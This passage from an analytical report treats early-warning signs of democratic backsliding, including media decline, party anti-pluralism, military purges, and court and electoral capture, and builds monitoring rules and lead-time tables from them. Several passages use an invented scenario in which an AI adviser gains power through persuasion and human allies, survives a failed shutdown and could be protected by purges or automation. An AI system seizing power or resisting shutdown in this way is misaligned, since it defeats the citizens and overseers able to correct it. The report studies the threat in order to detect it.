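Other research suggests that leaders start with the press. Sato and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by Hellmeier and colleagues of the eight most prominent autocratizers between 2010 and 2020, which found that their governments typically repressed the media, universities and civil society before they tried to change formal institutions such as elections. More recent figures seem consistent with this order. Nord and colleagues found that media censorship had worsened substantially in 32 of the 44 countries autocratizing in 2025, and repression of civil society in 30. The legislature's willingness to investigate had fallen in 20, and executive oversight in 19.

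Those counts show what is most common, which may not be what comes first. They also include countries that were already autocracies when the decline began, such as Togo and Mozambique, whose parliaments had less independence to lose. The 2021 comparison and the later study agree that the media decline before elections do, and disagree only about whether parliament and the courts decline before the media.

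The order of decline depends partly on the period. Before 1994, horizontal and diagonal accountability fell at nearly the same point, with average scores of 9.6 and 7.6. Sato and colleagues attribute this to who was attacking democracy. In the earlier period, democratic governments often restricted speech and association themselves to contain extremists. More recent leaders have tended to win office without facing repression, often by promising a better kind of democracy, and could then move against the courts and parliament immediately. The score for the highest court's independence rose from 5 before 1994 to 18 afterwards, while the score for civil society groups' freedom to form and operate fell from 15 to 4.

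Period alone cannot explain why the two findings differ, because all eight prominent autocratizers belong to the later period, when horizontal accountability fell well ahead of the rest. Democratic experience explains more of the difference. Courts and parliaments are harder to subdue in countries with a long democratic history, so a leader there may do better to begin with easier targets. Academic and cultural freedom scored 13 in the more experienced democracies and 0 in the others, while repression of civil society scored 5 and −6 respectively.

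Even in the experienced democracies, horizontal accountability still fell first on average, so experience narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from averaging, since diagonal accountability includes indicators that scored very differently. In the breakdown cases, government censorship of the media scored 17, higher than any of the court indicators, while the range of political views in the media scored −17. A leader can start censoring on the first day but take years to drive opposing views off the air.

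Where decline is likely to start therefore depends on the country. The first signs will probably come from the courts, the auditors and the electoral authority in a young democracy with a newly elected strongman, but may come from universities, broadcasters and charities in an old democracy. This rule has limits, since the United States has a long democratic history, yet by the end of 2025 its legislative constraints had fallen further than its freedom of expression.

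An AI system that gained power by persuasion could reverse the usual order of decline without anyone noticing. In the invented republic, the adviser was shaping what people read three years before its allies packed the court. But most of V-Dem's diagonal indicators measure what governments and employers do to critics, such as censorship, harassment and bans on organisations, and the adviser did none of this. Experts might have recorded a narrower range of views in the media, but that indicator usually falls late. The republic's recorded decline would therefore have started with the court, and an observer relying on the usual order would have thought it was at an early stage.

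### What changes before the institutions do

All this evidence comes from countries that were already declining, so it can't show what made them start. *Autocratic Counterfactuals* (van Lit 2026) compares them with countries that didn't start. For each of 50 episodes of decline led by an elected government, van Lit looked for countries that did not autocratize but had closely resembled the declining country in the years beforehand in every institutional respect but one. Changing which respect was allowed to differ produced 21 comparisons, each designed to isolate a single factor, such as the strength of the judiciary.

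No single formal institution, on paper or in practice, clearly lowered the odds that a decline would begin. Lower ideological polarization, meaning that the political camps were closer in their views, did lower those odds. With 21 comparisons, one might look significant by chance, but van Lit reports that this result was consistent and robust.

The study is about how declines start, so it does not contradict the idea that falling oversight shows a decline is under way. But it means that strong courts give little reason to assume a country is safe. Van Lit also points out that a democracy may have survived only because nobody has tried to undermine it, like a driver without a seatbelt who has never had an accident.

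Party politics may give earlier warning. Angiolillo, Wiebrecht and Lindberg (2025), in *Party Systems, Democratic Positions, and Regime Changes*, built an index of how committed a country's parties are to democracy. It draws on expert ratings of 3,467 parties in 178 countries between 1970 and 2019. Each party gets an anti-pluralism score from 0 to 1, based on its commitment to political pluralism, its respect for opponents, its support for minority rights and its rejection of violence. The index weights these scores by the parties' shares of seats in parliament:

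party-system index = 1 − the sum of (anti-pluralism score × seat share)

Take a parliament in which one party has 60% of the seats and a score of 0.1, and another has 40% and a score of 0.3. The sum is 0.06 + 0.12, so the index is 0.82. If the second party radicalises to 0.8 without gaining a seat, the index falls to 0.62. If the two then swap seat shares at the next election, it falls to 0.48. The first drop comes while the radical party is still in opposition and has changed no institution. (The published index also rescales the result to run from 0 to 1.)

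In India the party index fell from 0.82 in 1980 to 0.45 in 2014, as the Bharatiya Janata Party became more anti-pluralist and won more seats. Over the same years the Electoral Democracy Index fell only from 0.65 to 0.62. Angiolillo and colleagues present the drop in the party index as an early warning, more than ten years ahead of the institutional decline.

Their own statistics suggest a shorter window. A fall in the party index over one or two elections made the start of a decline more likely, but a fall over three elections did not. They conclude that anti-pluralist parties have up to about eight years to act on their gains. India's slide took 34 years, so it illustrates the pattern poorly. An alarm raised in 1990 would have come almost two decades before the decline that the ERT rules date from 2009. The experts also rated the parties of the 1980s long afterwards, knowing what had followed.

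The effect is also small. For each 1% fall in the index since the last election, the chance that a decline would begin rose by about 0.7%, so a fall of a fifth would raise a 2% risk to about 2.3%. The level of the index matters more, but even at the riskiest score, 0.41, the risk was only about 10% a year. In Germany the index dropped from 0.97 to 0.87 when the Alternative for Germany entered parliament in 2017, but the country's electoral democracy score had hardly changed by 2023.

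The gap between parties and institutions is a more practical signal. Declines were more likely to start where the Electoral Democracy Index was higher than the party index, meaning the institutions were more democratic than the politicians running them. The United States may have been developing such a gap. Using the same party data, the V-Dem Institute found in a briefing that the Republican Party's rhetoric had moved closer to that of the AKP, President Erdoğan's party in Türkiye, and Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary.

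The party data would be less useful for identifying an AI system's human allies. The anti-pluralism score measures traits such as demonising opponents or condoning violence. A courteous party that respected minorities could score close to 0 even if it wanted to hand the voter register to an AI adviser. Observers would need a separate measure of how much authority parties propose to transfer to AI systems, and no one has past data to calibrate it.

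### How fast declines go

The order of decline does not show how fast it happened. Pairwise domination analysis merges unchanged years by design, so a country that went through the example's five stages in five years would look the same as one that took twenty.

The 34 episodes on the list by Sato and colleagues that began in 1994 or later and ended in breakdown had a median length of five years, from listed start to listed end. Nine lasted two years or less, and India's lasted 21. Some of the shortest were coups, but an elected leader can also bring about a breakdown quickly. Patrice Talon became president of Benin in a relatively free election in 2016. According to Nord and colleagues, autocratization there began in 2018, and democracy had broken down by 2019.

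Nord and colleagues compared the United States' 0.18 fall on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025 with the early years of other well-known declines. A fall of the same size took more than four years in Hungary under Orbán, eight in Serbia under Aleksandar Vučić, and about ten in both India under Narendra Modi and Türkiye under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan.

These figures depend on which year is counted as the start of the decline. Under the current ERT rules, India's decline began five years before Modi took office, while Sato and colleagues, using an older version of the data, date it from 2000. The comparison also leaves out the quickest cases, since it covers only prominent autocratizers. The American figure might be too low because its election scores still reflect the 2024 vote.

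Two countries can fall equally far in the index and differ in how close they are to hardening. The American loss came largely from Congress and civil liberties. A country that lost the same 0.18 through a captured electoral authority would be in much greater danger, even if the loss had taken ten years. The speed of decline shows how quickly an observer has to work, but the removal test depends on which institutions have fallen.

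Annual scores also can't show the order of a fast decline. In the American data, executive oversight, legislative investigation and freedom of expression all fell sharply between one annual reading and the next, so only dated events can show which fell first.

An AI-directed process might be even faster. The table shows how long the human intervals would be if the process ran four or ten times as fast, though nobody knows whether either figure is realistic.

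| Country | Time to fall as far as the US did in 2025 | Four times faster | Ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | over 4 years | just over 1 year | about 5 months |
| Serbia | 8 years | 2 years | about 10 months |
| India and Türkiye | about 10 years | about 2.5 years | about 1 year |

Suppose that hardening came at the end of the fall, and that verifying the warning, deciding and responding took six months, as in the invented republic. If the fall were ten times as fast, Hungary's interval would be too short for any response, even if the first report arrived instantly. Serbia would have about four months for the report to arrive, and India and Türkiye about six. An annual index could easily miss all three. If the fall were four times as fast, Hungary would have a little over six months, which is enough time for a weekly log of events but not always for an annual index. The other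 three countries would have at least 18 months, so even an annual index would normally arrive in time.

AI would probably shorten some stages more than others. The time between a party's change of position and its arrival in government depends on elections, so persuasion can shorten it only by winning sooner. The time between weakening the auditors and capturing the electoral authority depends more on finding willing staff and drafting new rules, where AI would save the most time. The process would therefore speed up most after the allies had taken office, when institutions are already declining.

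That timing is awkward for anyone relying on the party index, which changes only at elections, as do V-Dem's ratings of election quality. In the invented republic, the index would not have changed between the allies' victory and the failed shutdown unless the country had held another national election in those two years.

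## Watching for purges of the armed forces, police and intelligence services

A change of army chief or police commander usually becomes public within days, whether or not an election is near. Such a change matters to the removal test because every other check depends on someone obeying it. A court can rule that a president must leave office, and an electoral authority can declare the challenger elected, but if the president refuses to go, soldiers and police officers have to decide whose instructions to follow.

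A leader who has lost public support may be able to stay in power with only a few army units in the capital if the rest stay in their barracks.

### How leaders secure the forces

Most research on this subject is about dictators, who have good reason to fear their own officers. *Purging Militaries* (Sudduth 2021) cites an estimate that about three quarters of the dictators who lose power lose it to a coup. Political scientists call the measures leaders take to prevent coups "coup-proofing". The same measures can protect an elected leader from officers who would refuse an unlawful order.

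Dismissal is the bluntest measure. A gentler one is a reshuffle, which moves commanders to other posts before they can build a following. *Reshuffles or Dismissals?* (Baturo and Olar, 2026) describes how Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled Zaire, moved his regional commissioners at least once a year. A leader can also divide the forces so that no single commander has enough of them to act alone. Tasnim's *Over 1,600 Turkish Military Personnel Discharged after Failed Coup Attempt* reported that the Turkish government put the gendarmerie and the coast guard under the interior ministry in July 2016.

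Loyalty tests take effect at promotion time, when a leader can pass over officers with the wrong views without dismissing anyone. Removing military lawyers and inspectors is even less noticeable. Lawyers tell commanders whether an order is legal, and inspectors investigate abuses. Without them, an officer who doubts an order has less support for refusing it.

### Why leaders purge when they are safe

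Sudduth's dataset covers 566 leaders in 116 authoritarian countries between 1965 and 2005, including some who never purged anyone, and records 1,007 military purges. It defines a purge as any forced removal of people with legitimate access to armed force, from junior soldiers and police officers up to defence ministers. For each purge, researchers recorded the date, the posts affected, the number of people removed, whether the leader used violence, and the apparent reasons. They included dismissals for incompetence or crime because leaders often give those grounds when they want to remove a rival, so some of the 1,007 cases were probably ordinary dismissals.

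In most regions, an autocracy had about a one in four chance of at least one purge in any given year, so a single purge in an autocracy is little help in predicting what comes next. No comparable base rate exists for democracies. Sudduth calls for data on purges in democracies, and mentions Hungary, Türkiye and the United States as reasons to collect it.

It seems natural to expect leaders to purge when they feel threatened. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues the opposite, because a purge can provoke the very coup it is meant to prevent. In her model, officers have a probability p₁ of succeeding if they attempt a coup now, and would have a probability p₂ later if the leader left them alone. A purge of severity c reduces the later probability to p₂/(1 + c). The officers tolerate the purge as long as waiting leaves them no worse off:

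p₂/(1 + c) ≥ p₁, or equivalently c ≤ p₂/p₁ − 1

Suppose the officers' chance of a successful coup is 20% today and would recover to 50%. The leader can purge up to a severity of 1.5, which keeps their future chance at 20%. If their chance is already 50%, even a mild purge gives them a reason to strike at once. The leader's best time to purge is therefore when the officers are temporarily weak.

Sudduth tested this on an earlier dataset of 438 leaders in 111 countries from 1969 to 2003, which left out purely non-political dismissals. Leaders who took power in a coup were most likely to purge in their first years, when their estimated risk of being overthrown was lowest. Leaders who came to power in other ways purged least at first, when their estimated risk was high. Overall, leaders also purged more, and targeted higher ranks, when the risk fell below what was usual for their country. These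 risks are statistical estimates because the true chance of a coup can't be observed, but Sudduth (2023), in *Replication Data for: Coup risk, coup-proofing and leader survival*, reports the same pattern with a different estimate that combines several indicators.

Leaders sometimes misjudge when to dismiss a commander. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, who was abroad. Officers loyal to Musharraf ignored the new chief and overthrew Sharif within 17 hours.

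If Sudduth is right, a purge that meets no resistance is partly a sign that the leader is already strong, which makes it a late warning. In the invented republic, the president's allies purged the police only after capturing the court and the electoral authority. The purge came about nine months before hardening was complete. A response needs six months, so even a weekly log of events would leave less than three months to spare.

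However, a purge takes full effect only some time after it is announced. New commanders need time to win control of their units, and in Sudduth's model the officers keep their full strength until the second period. A legislature that must confirm the successors could use this interval to reject them or demand an explanation.

### Quiet reshuffles

Baturo and Olar studied the cabinets of 402 authoritarian leaders between 1967 and 2020 and found that dismissals and reshuffles had opposite effects. As the share of ministers dismissed increased from its lowest to its highest level, a leader's estimated risk of losing office in a given year rose from 6.5% to about 23.5%. As the share of ministers reshuffled increased, the risk fell from 12% to 4%. Dismissals frighten the remaining ministers and give them a reason to move against the leader first. A reshuffled minister loses a power base but keeps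 a stake in the government.

This finding can be reconciled with Sudduth's, since a leader may choose a safe moment for one purge and still become less safe by making a habit of dismissals. Baturo and Olar also found that dismissals did not raise the leader's risk after a failed coup, which fits Sudduth's argument. Their data cover ministers and members of communist parties' ruling committees, so the results may not hold for generals.

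Counting only dismissals can miss a leader making his officials dependent on him, as it would have in Belarus. Between 1994 and 2020, Alexander Lukashenko had eight chiefs of the security police. Seven moved to other official posts, embassies or state companies, and one retired. When mass protests followed the rigged election of 2020, almost no senior officials defected.

### What carries over to elected governments

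An elected president in an established democracy can usually replace commanders lawfully and with hardly any fear of a coup. Sudduth's theory is then little help in predicting when a purge will happen, because the officers never pose much of a coup threat. The reactions of the legislature, the courts and the voters limit such a president instead. A purge that none of them resists may still be evidence of the president's strength, but over them rather than over the army.

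A dictator wants officers who will not seize power, while an elected leader who plans to stay after losing support needs officers who will carry out unlawful orders, or at least not stop others from doing so. That depends on more than the top commanders. In the 2021 study, Sudduth found that governments that had purged more than 100 people at once within the previous five years killed fewer civilians, though they were not significantly less likely to kill any. Purges of top commanders had no significant effect. She argues that large purges reduce the number of killings because they mostly hit the middle and lower ranks, which carry out repression, and leave them less able or willing to do it.

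When an AI system has human allies in office, a purge makes the forces loyal to the president, who could still turn against the system and order them to help shut it down. The purge therefore protects the system only while the president supports it, unless automated systems have already replaced the people who would carry out the order.

### A rule for telling a purge from normal turnover

Every government replaces senior officers, so observers need a rule they can write down before the next dismissal. The five questions below draw on facts that usually become public within weeks.

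| Question | Normal turnover | Sign of a purge |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | End of a term, retirement age or the regular promotion round | Sudden, or well before the end of a term |
| Rank | Scattered or less powerful posts | A service chief, the head of the police or an intelligence agency, commanders near the capital, or over 10% of generals within a year |
| Stated grounds | Specific conduct that outsiders can check | No reason, the same wording for everyone, or beliefs and associations |
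| Replacement | The deputy or someone chosen in the usual way | Someone close to the leader or without the usual qualifications, or nobody |
| Oversight | Lawyers and inspectors stay or have prompt successors | The leader removes them, lowers their rank or leaves their posts empty for over 90 days |

A set of dismissals counts as a purge if the timing is abnormal and at least three of the five answers point to a purge, including the answer on replacement or the one on oversight. Those two answers are the best outside evidence of purpose, because they show whether the leader is installing loyal people or weakening the institution. Stated grounds are less reliable, since a government can invent misconduct and can also have good reasons not to discuss a real case in public.

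The cut-offs are judgement calls that nobody has tested on past cases. It would help if two people coded each event separately and a third settled disagreements, much as Sudduth's team did. Reshuffles need their own log, since the rule will usually not count an officer who moves to a comparable post.

Applied to four recent cases, the rule gives these results:

| Question | Türkiye, July 2016 | US commanders and lawyers, February 2025 | US Army chief, April 2026 | US chief planner, October 2026 |
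|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rank | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stated grounds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Oversight | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Result | Purge | Purge | Borderline | Not on present evidence |

### Türkiye after the failed coup

On 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish military tried to overthrow the government with tanks and warplanes. The government blamed followers of Fethullah Gülen, a preacher living in the United States, who denied involvement. Twelve days later, an emergency decree dismissed 1,684 members of the armed forces. They included 149 of the country's 325 generals and admirals, and none of them could appeal, according to Al-Monitor (2016).

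Hürriyet Daily News' *Shake up in Turkish military as thousands sacked after coup attempt* noted that the decree came one day before the annual meeting of the Supreme Military Council, which decides promotions and retirements. The government could have waited a day and gone through the council, as it normally would. The decree's stated grounds, as printed in Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt Decree Law No. 668*, were a "relation, connection or contact" with Gülen's movement, so it required no finding that an individual had joined the coup.

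The question about replacement is the hardest to answer here. Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkey’s top brass remains in posts after post-coup attempt reshuffle* reported that the top commanders kept their posts and several colonels became generals. But a second decree, which dismissed another 1,389 people, also changed the membership of the council that decides promotions, according to Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt Decree Law No. 669*. Defense Mirror's *Turkish Military Loses 40 Percent Number Of Generals, Admirals* (2017) reported that a year later the number of generals and admirals had fallen from 326 to 196 through dismissals, retirements and resignations. Many posts were evidently unfilled, which is why the table has a yes.

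President Erdoğan said the Gülen movement had built a "parallel state" inside the military, the media and the civil service, while critics thought he was using the coup to tighten his grip on power, the Vietnamese broadcaster VOV reported at the time. Both may be right. The coup attempt was real, and any government would have removed the officers behind it, but the scale of the purge is harder to explain that way. *Turkey's post-coup crackdown, 10 years on*, by the Stockholm Center for Freedom, an advocacy group critical of the government, counts 26,206 people expelled from the armed forces and 34,636 from the police. The defence minister gave a similar figure for the military, 24,706, in November 2022, according to Daily Sabah (2022).

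The case closely matches Sudduth's suggestion that a failed coup, like a successful one, temporarily weakens officers by showing them that the leader has enough support to win. It also shows how little warning a purge can give. Nearly half of the generals lost their posts in one day, and an observer who began collecting evidence that evening would have been too late to help prevent it.

### The United States since 2025

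On 21 February 2025 President Trump dismissed General Charles Q. Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the country's top military officer, 16 months into a four-year term. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismissed the head of the navy and the second-highest officer in the air force. He also removed the top lawyers of the army and the air force.

Hegseth said the president deserved to pick his own team and that earlier presidents had also changed commanders. AP's *Hegseth says he fired the top military lawyers* (2025) noted that past Pentagon leaders had routinely explained such dismissals. Brown's successor, the retired general Dan Caine, did not meet the legal requirements for the post, though the president may waive them.

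The lawyers' dismissal bears most directly on whether officers would refuse an unlawful order. Hegseth said he did not want "roadblocks to orders that are given by a commander-in-chief". The navy's top lawyer had already retired, so the dismissals left all three services without a permanent top lawyer, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?*. Hegseth also planned to lower the posts by one rank, which a former holder said would shut the lawyers out of key meetings. Charles Dunlap, a retired military lawyer, also objected to the lower rank, but he wrote of the dismissals that an administration is entitled to leaders who will carry out its policies if they are legal. Some lawyers and officers had complained for years that legal advice had become too restrictive in combat.

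A month earlier, Trump had dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, with identical emails that cited "changing priorities". A federal judge found that he had probably broken the law but refused to reinstate the eight who sued, according to AM 920 The Answer's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general*. DoD OIG's *Press Releases* show that the Pentagon had a new inspector general by spring 2026, so observers now have to look at what the new inspector investigates.

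The later cases are less clear. Hegseth forced the army's chief of staff, General Randy George, to retire in April 2026, more than a year before his term ended. An official said only that it was time for a change. George's deputy, General Christopher LaNeve, took over, as is usual. But LaNeve had been deputy for only two months, and TRT World's *Here's how Pete Hegseth sent a seismic shock across US military* quoted a Pentagon spokesman who called him "completely trusted by Secretary Hegseth". Defence24's *Trump appoints new US Army Chief of Staff* (2026) reported that LaNeve served as acting chief for months before Trump nominated him for the post. Whether this is a purge depends on how much weight an observer gives the spokesman's remark.

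In October 2026 Hegseth dismissed Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, the military's chief planner. Sylvia's predecessor had been forced out just over a year earlier (Cook, 2026, *Hegseth fires top military planner*). According to El Cronista's *The ‘Pentagon purge’ explained*, the Pentagon gave a specific reason this time, an investigation into leaks of classified information, and said it had referred the case to the Justice Department. Outsiders will eventually be able to check this account. If the case produces no result and a loyalist gets the job, the coding of this dismissal should change.

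Hegseth has also ordered a 20% cut in the roughly 800 posts for generals and admirals by 1 January 2027. He calls it accountability and says it removes unnecessary layers. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, called it the purge of a generation of leaders. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said there might be a case for trimming a top-heavy military, but he wanted to see it first (Los Angeles Times, *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals*, 2026). Rounds's position is sensible, because a cut becomes a purge only if the choice of who goes depends on loyalty.

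A US official told NPR that Defense Secretary Hegseth was weeding out senior officers he considered ideologically incompatible (*Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers*, 2026). The Pentagon called the reporting fake news and its promotions "apolitical and unbiased". By September, more than 80 generals and admirals, nearly 10% of the senior leadership, had lost their posts or been denied promotion, according to a New York Times count cited in MundoNow's *Hegseth Military Purge?* (2026). More than half were reportedly Black or women.

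Hegseth himself has given an ideological reason, saying in September that generals who "clung to the woke department" no longer worked there, according to CBS News' *Hegseth says generals who "clung to the woke department* (2026). Jose Vasquez, an army veteran who leads the campaign group Common Defense, told Military Times' *Hegseth reportedly removes 2 Black, 2 female Army officers* (2026) that Hegseth was making the military "more loyal to him". The two claims differ because an officer who dislikes diversity programmes may still refuse to keep a defeated president in office. But officers who see colleagues lose promotions over their views learn that disagreement is risky, which could affect how they respond to a doubtful order.

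American voters and courts could still act against the government's wishes during this period. In February 2026 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from punishing Kelly for a video telling service members they could refuse illegal orders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Pentagon Can’t Punish Mark Kelly for ‘Illegal Orders’ Video* (2026). In November Nancy Lacore, an admiral Hegseth had fired without explanation, won a seat in Congress, as The Daily Beast's *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired* reported. Neither event tested whether the armed forces would obey an order to ignore an election result.

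### What nobody could know in South Korea

South Korea's armed forces faced such a test on 3 December 2024, when President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 pm and banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly. Soldiers arrived at the Assembly by helicopter and broke in through windows, while police blocked the gates. Lawmakers climbed the fences, and at about 1 am all 190 who got inside voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed about three hours later. The Assembly impeached him that month, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025.

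Some of the warning signs were public. Yoon's defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, had run his security service, and both Kim and the head of military counterintelligence had attended the same high school as Yoon. In August 2024 an opposition politician, Kim Min-seok, accused the government of preparing for martial law. The government denied it, and Kim Yong-hyun said at his confirmation hearing that the military would not go along with martial law.

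The coding rule would not have flagged this case. Presidents are free to replace defence ministers, and the generals whose troops went to the Assembly had received their commands in a regular round of promotions in November 2023. The school ties would have counted under replacement, but the timing was normal. A leader can therefore attempt to rule by force without a purge, by waiting for posts to fall vacant and filling them with people he trusts.

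Those appointees sent soldiers to the Assembly but could not get them to remove the lawmakers. A colonel in the capital's defence command testified that he was ordered to bring lawmakers out of the building and told reinforcements not to cross the bridge leading to it. A deputy head of the intelligence service testified that he had refused to help with arrests. Yoon denied ordering the removal of lawmakers, but the Constitutional Court found that he had given the order. The court attributed the Assembly's quick vote partly to citizens' resistance and partly to soldiers and police carrying out their orders half-heartedly.

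Outsiders could have listed the commanders, their ties to the president and the units closest to the capital. They could also have known that the constitution lets a majority of the Assembly end martial law. They could not have known about the private planning, or what a particular colonel would do when the order came. Many of the soldiers probably didn't know what they would do either, since some learned where they were going only on the way.

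Recording how the forces treat people who have refused unlawful orders is more useful than surveying officers, because those who say they would refuse may obey when their commander is on the phone. If a colonel who held back his troops keeps his career, the next officer has less to fear from refusing. If he is dismissed after news coverage has ended, a log of dismissals will still show it.

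## Watching changes to courts and electoral bodies

An officer who doubts an order probably finds it easier to refuse once a court has ruled against it. Many changes that weaken courts and electoral authorities first appear in a published bill, which outsiders can read before it takes effect.

There is some evidence that strong courts help democracies survive. *How democracies prevail* (2021) examined 96 episodes of decline in democracies since 1900. Countries with stronger judicial constraints on the executive were less likely to start declining and, once in decline, more likely to avoid breakdown. However, Van Lit's comparisons found no clear effect of strong courts on whether a decline begins, and countries with strong courts differ from others in many ways that could explain the 2021 findings. The removal test gives a more direct reason to watch courts, because in most countries judges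 hear the final appeal over who may stand for election and who has won.

### Signals from the courts

Adding seats and filling them with supporters is the best-known of many ways to capture a court. *Comparative court packing* (Kosař and Šipulová, 2023) describes a plan by Argentina's President Alfonsín to shrink the supreme court so that sitting judges would have to resign. The table lists the main changes, what each makes possible, and the closest indicator in the *V-Dem Codebook v15* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2025).

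| Change | What it makes possible | Closest V-Dem indicator | Usually visible first in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A new majority without removing anyone | Court packing (v2jupack) | Draft law |
| Retirement age | Removing many senior judges without accusing any of them | Judicial purges (v2jupurge) | Draft law |
| Appointment | Giving every later vacancy to the government's candidate | High court independence (v2juhcind), but only later | Draft law |
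| Discipline | Punishing judges for their rulings | Judicial purges | Draft law, then conduct |
| Jurisdiction | Putting whole subjects beyond the court's reach | Judicial reform (v2jureform) | Draft law |
| Defiance | Leaving rulings without effect | Compliance with high court (v2juhccomp) | Conduct |

The indicators capture some of these changes poorly. The court-packing indicator covers politically motivated increases in the number of judges, so it may not change at all when a government rewrites the nomination rule and waits for vacancies. V-Dem's index of judicial constraints measures how independently judges rule and whether the government obeys them, but doesn't count packing or purges. It therefore falls only once new judges start to rule differently or the government starts to ignore the old ones.

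Verbal attacks often come before structural changes. The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset and Autocratic Consolidation Event Dataset Codebook v.7* (2025) classes threats and insults against judges as precursors of erosion, and structural changes such as court packing as symptoms. Its categories are useful for anyone keeping a log of such events. The dataset is too slow for early warning, because it draws on student case studies and annual Freedom House reports, and the autumn 2025 version stops at 2023.

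### Signals from electoral bodies

Sato and colleagues found that electoral authorities lost autonomy relatively early in democracies that broke down, though that evidence is weak. V-Dem's *Structure of Aggregation* lists autonomy and capacity as separate parts of the clean elections index. An observer should also assess them separately, because a well-funded authority that is loyal to the government needs a different response from an honest one that lacks staff.

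| Change | What it makes possible | Closest V-Dem indicator | Usually visible first in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the authority | Ruling-party control of decisions on registration, complaints and results | EMB autonomy (v2elembaut) | Draft law |
| Its budget | Too few staff or polling stations, or dependence on the government's goodwill | EMB capacity (v2elembcap) | Budget bill |
| Voter register | Leaving out opponents, or keeping names that others can vote under | Election voter registry (v2elrgstry) | Conduct |
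| Candidate bans | Removing the strongest challenger before the vote | Party ban (v2psparban), barriers to parties (v2psbars) | Draft law or legal proceedings |
| Who counts and certifies | Altering or withholding results | Other voting irregularities (v2elirreg) | Draft law, then conduct |

Neither indicator listed for candidate bans is designed to capture the exclusion of one person, which may be all a government needs. In Venezuela, the comptroller general, Elvis Amoroso, barred the opposition leader María Corina Machado from office in June 2023 and became head of the electoral council two months later. In July 2024 the council declared President Maduro re-elected without publishing results for each polling station. A log that tracked people as well as laws would have linked the ban to Amoroso's appointment almost a year before the vote.

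An electoral authority is in more danger once the governing party controls the court that protected it. In early 2023, Mexico's governing party passed a law that would have cut much of the electoral institute's professional staff, but the Supreme Court struck it down by June.

### Five timelines

Measuring how much warning these signals give requires a start date and an end date for each case. The start date here is when a public act first directly weakened or defied the institution. The end date is when the institution could no longer be expected to rule or decide against the government. Both dates require judgement. For Mexico and Georgia, the end date marks when the risk became serious, because people still dispute how much was lost.

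Viktor Orbán's Fidesz won two thirds of the seats in Hungary's parliament in April 2010. In July it abolished the rule that gave each parliamentary party an equal voice in nominating constitutional judges. That summer it also replaced the members of the national election commission before their terms ended. On 26 October the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive 98% tax on severance pay. Three weeks later, and within five months of the change to the nomination rule, parliament removed most of the court's power to review tax and budget laws. In 2011 parliament enlarged the court from 11 judges to 15. By spring 2013, about 33 months after the nomination rule changed, judges chosen by Fidesz alone held a majority.

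In Poland, the party that lost the October 2015 election made the first questionable move. Shortly before the vote, the outgoing parliament elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, two of them to seats that would not fall vacant until December. The new parliament, led by the Law and Justice party, declared all five judges' elections void on 25 November and chose its own five a week later. President Duda swore in four of them hours before the tribunal ruled that three of the original judges had been lawfully elected. In March 2016 the government refused to publish a ruling against its new law on the tribunal. When the tribunal president's term ended that December, Duda replaced him with a judge Law and Justice had chosen, nearly 13 months after the new parliament voided the original judges' elections.

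In April 2020 President Nayib Bukele of El Salvador said he would not obey a Constitutional Chamber ruling on the detention of people who broke the pandemic lockdown. His party won a two-thirds majority in February 2021. When the new legislature first met, on 1 May, it dismissed the attorney general and all five of the chamber's judges and installed replacements the same night. Four months later the new judges allowed presidents to run for immediate re-election, which the constitution had long been understood to forbid. Bukele won again in February 2024, and in July 2025 the legislature abolished presidential term limits.

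President López Obrador of Mexico proposed on 5 February 2024 that voters elect all judges. His party, Morena, won large majorities in June, and Congress adopted the change in September. In November, seven of the 11 Supreme Court judges backed a proposal to strike down parts of the change, one short of the eight needed. About 13% of voters took part in the first judicial election, in June 2025, and a new Supreme Court of nine members took office on 1 September. The government argued that elections would end corruption and nepotism in the courts. Elected judges could in principle rule against the government, so the new court's record in cases the government wants to win will be better evidence of government control than how its members were chosen.

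By December 2023 the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, had criticised a draft law on Georgia's Central Election Commission. Parliament adopted the changes in early 2024. They transferred the power to nominate the election commission's chair and non-party members from the president, a critic of the ruling Georgian Dream party, to the speaker of parliament. They also allowed a simple majority to elect the nominees if a broader vote failed. Georgian Dream won the election of 26 October 2024 by the official count, but opposition parties and the president rejected the result. A district judge annulled the results of 30 polling stations because voters' choices had been visible, but an appeal court reversed the decision.

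The next table applies the formula for usable lead time to these cases. It allows six months to verify, decide and respond, as in the invented republic, and assumes that a signal appears in a log immediately and in an annual index the following March. Figures are in months and rounded.

| Case | First signal to end date | Wait for annual index | Usable lead time, event log | Usable lead time, annual index |
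|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 33 | 8 | 27 | 19 |
| Mexico | 19 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Poland | 13 | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| El Salvador | 12 | 11 | 6 | −5 |
| Georgia | 10 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

These figures favor both the index and the log, because they assume that the index would have clearly registered the first signal and they use log signals chosen in hindsight. In April 2020 many governments were clashing with judges over pandemic rules, and few observers would have treated Bukele's defiance as a warning of the dismissals that followed. If the dismissals themselves count as the first signal, El Salvador's usable lead time is about minus six months.

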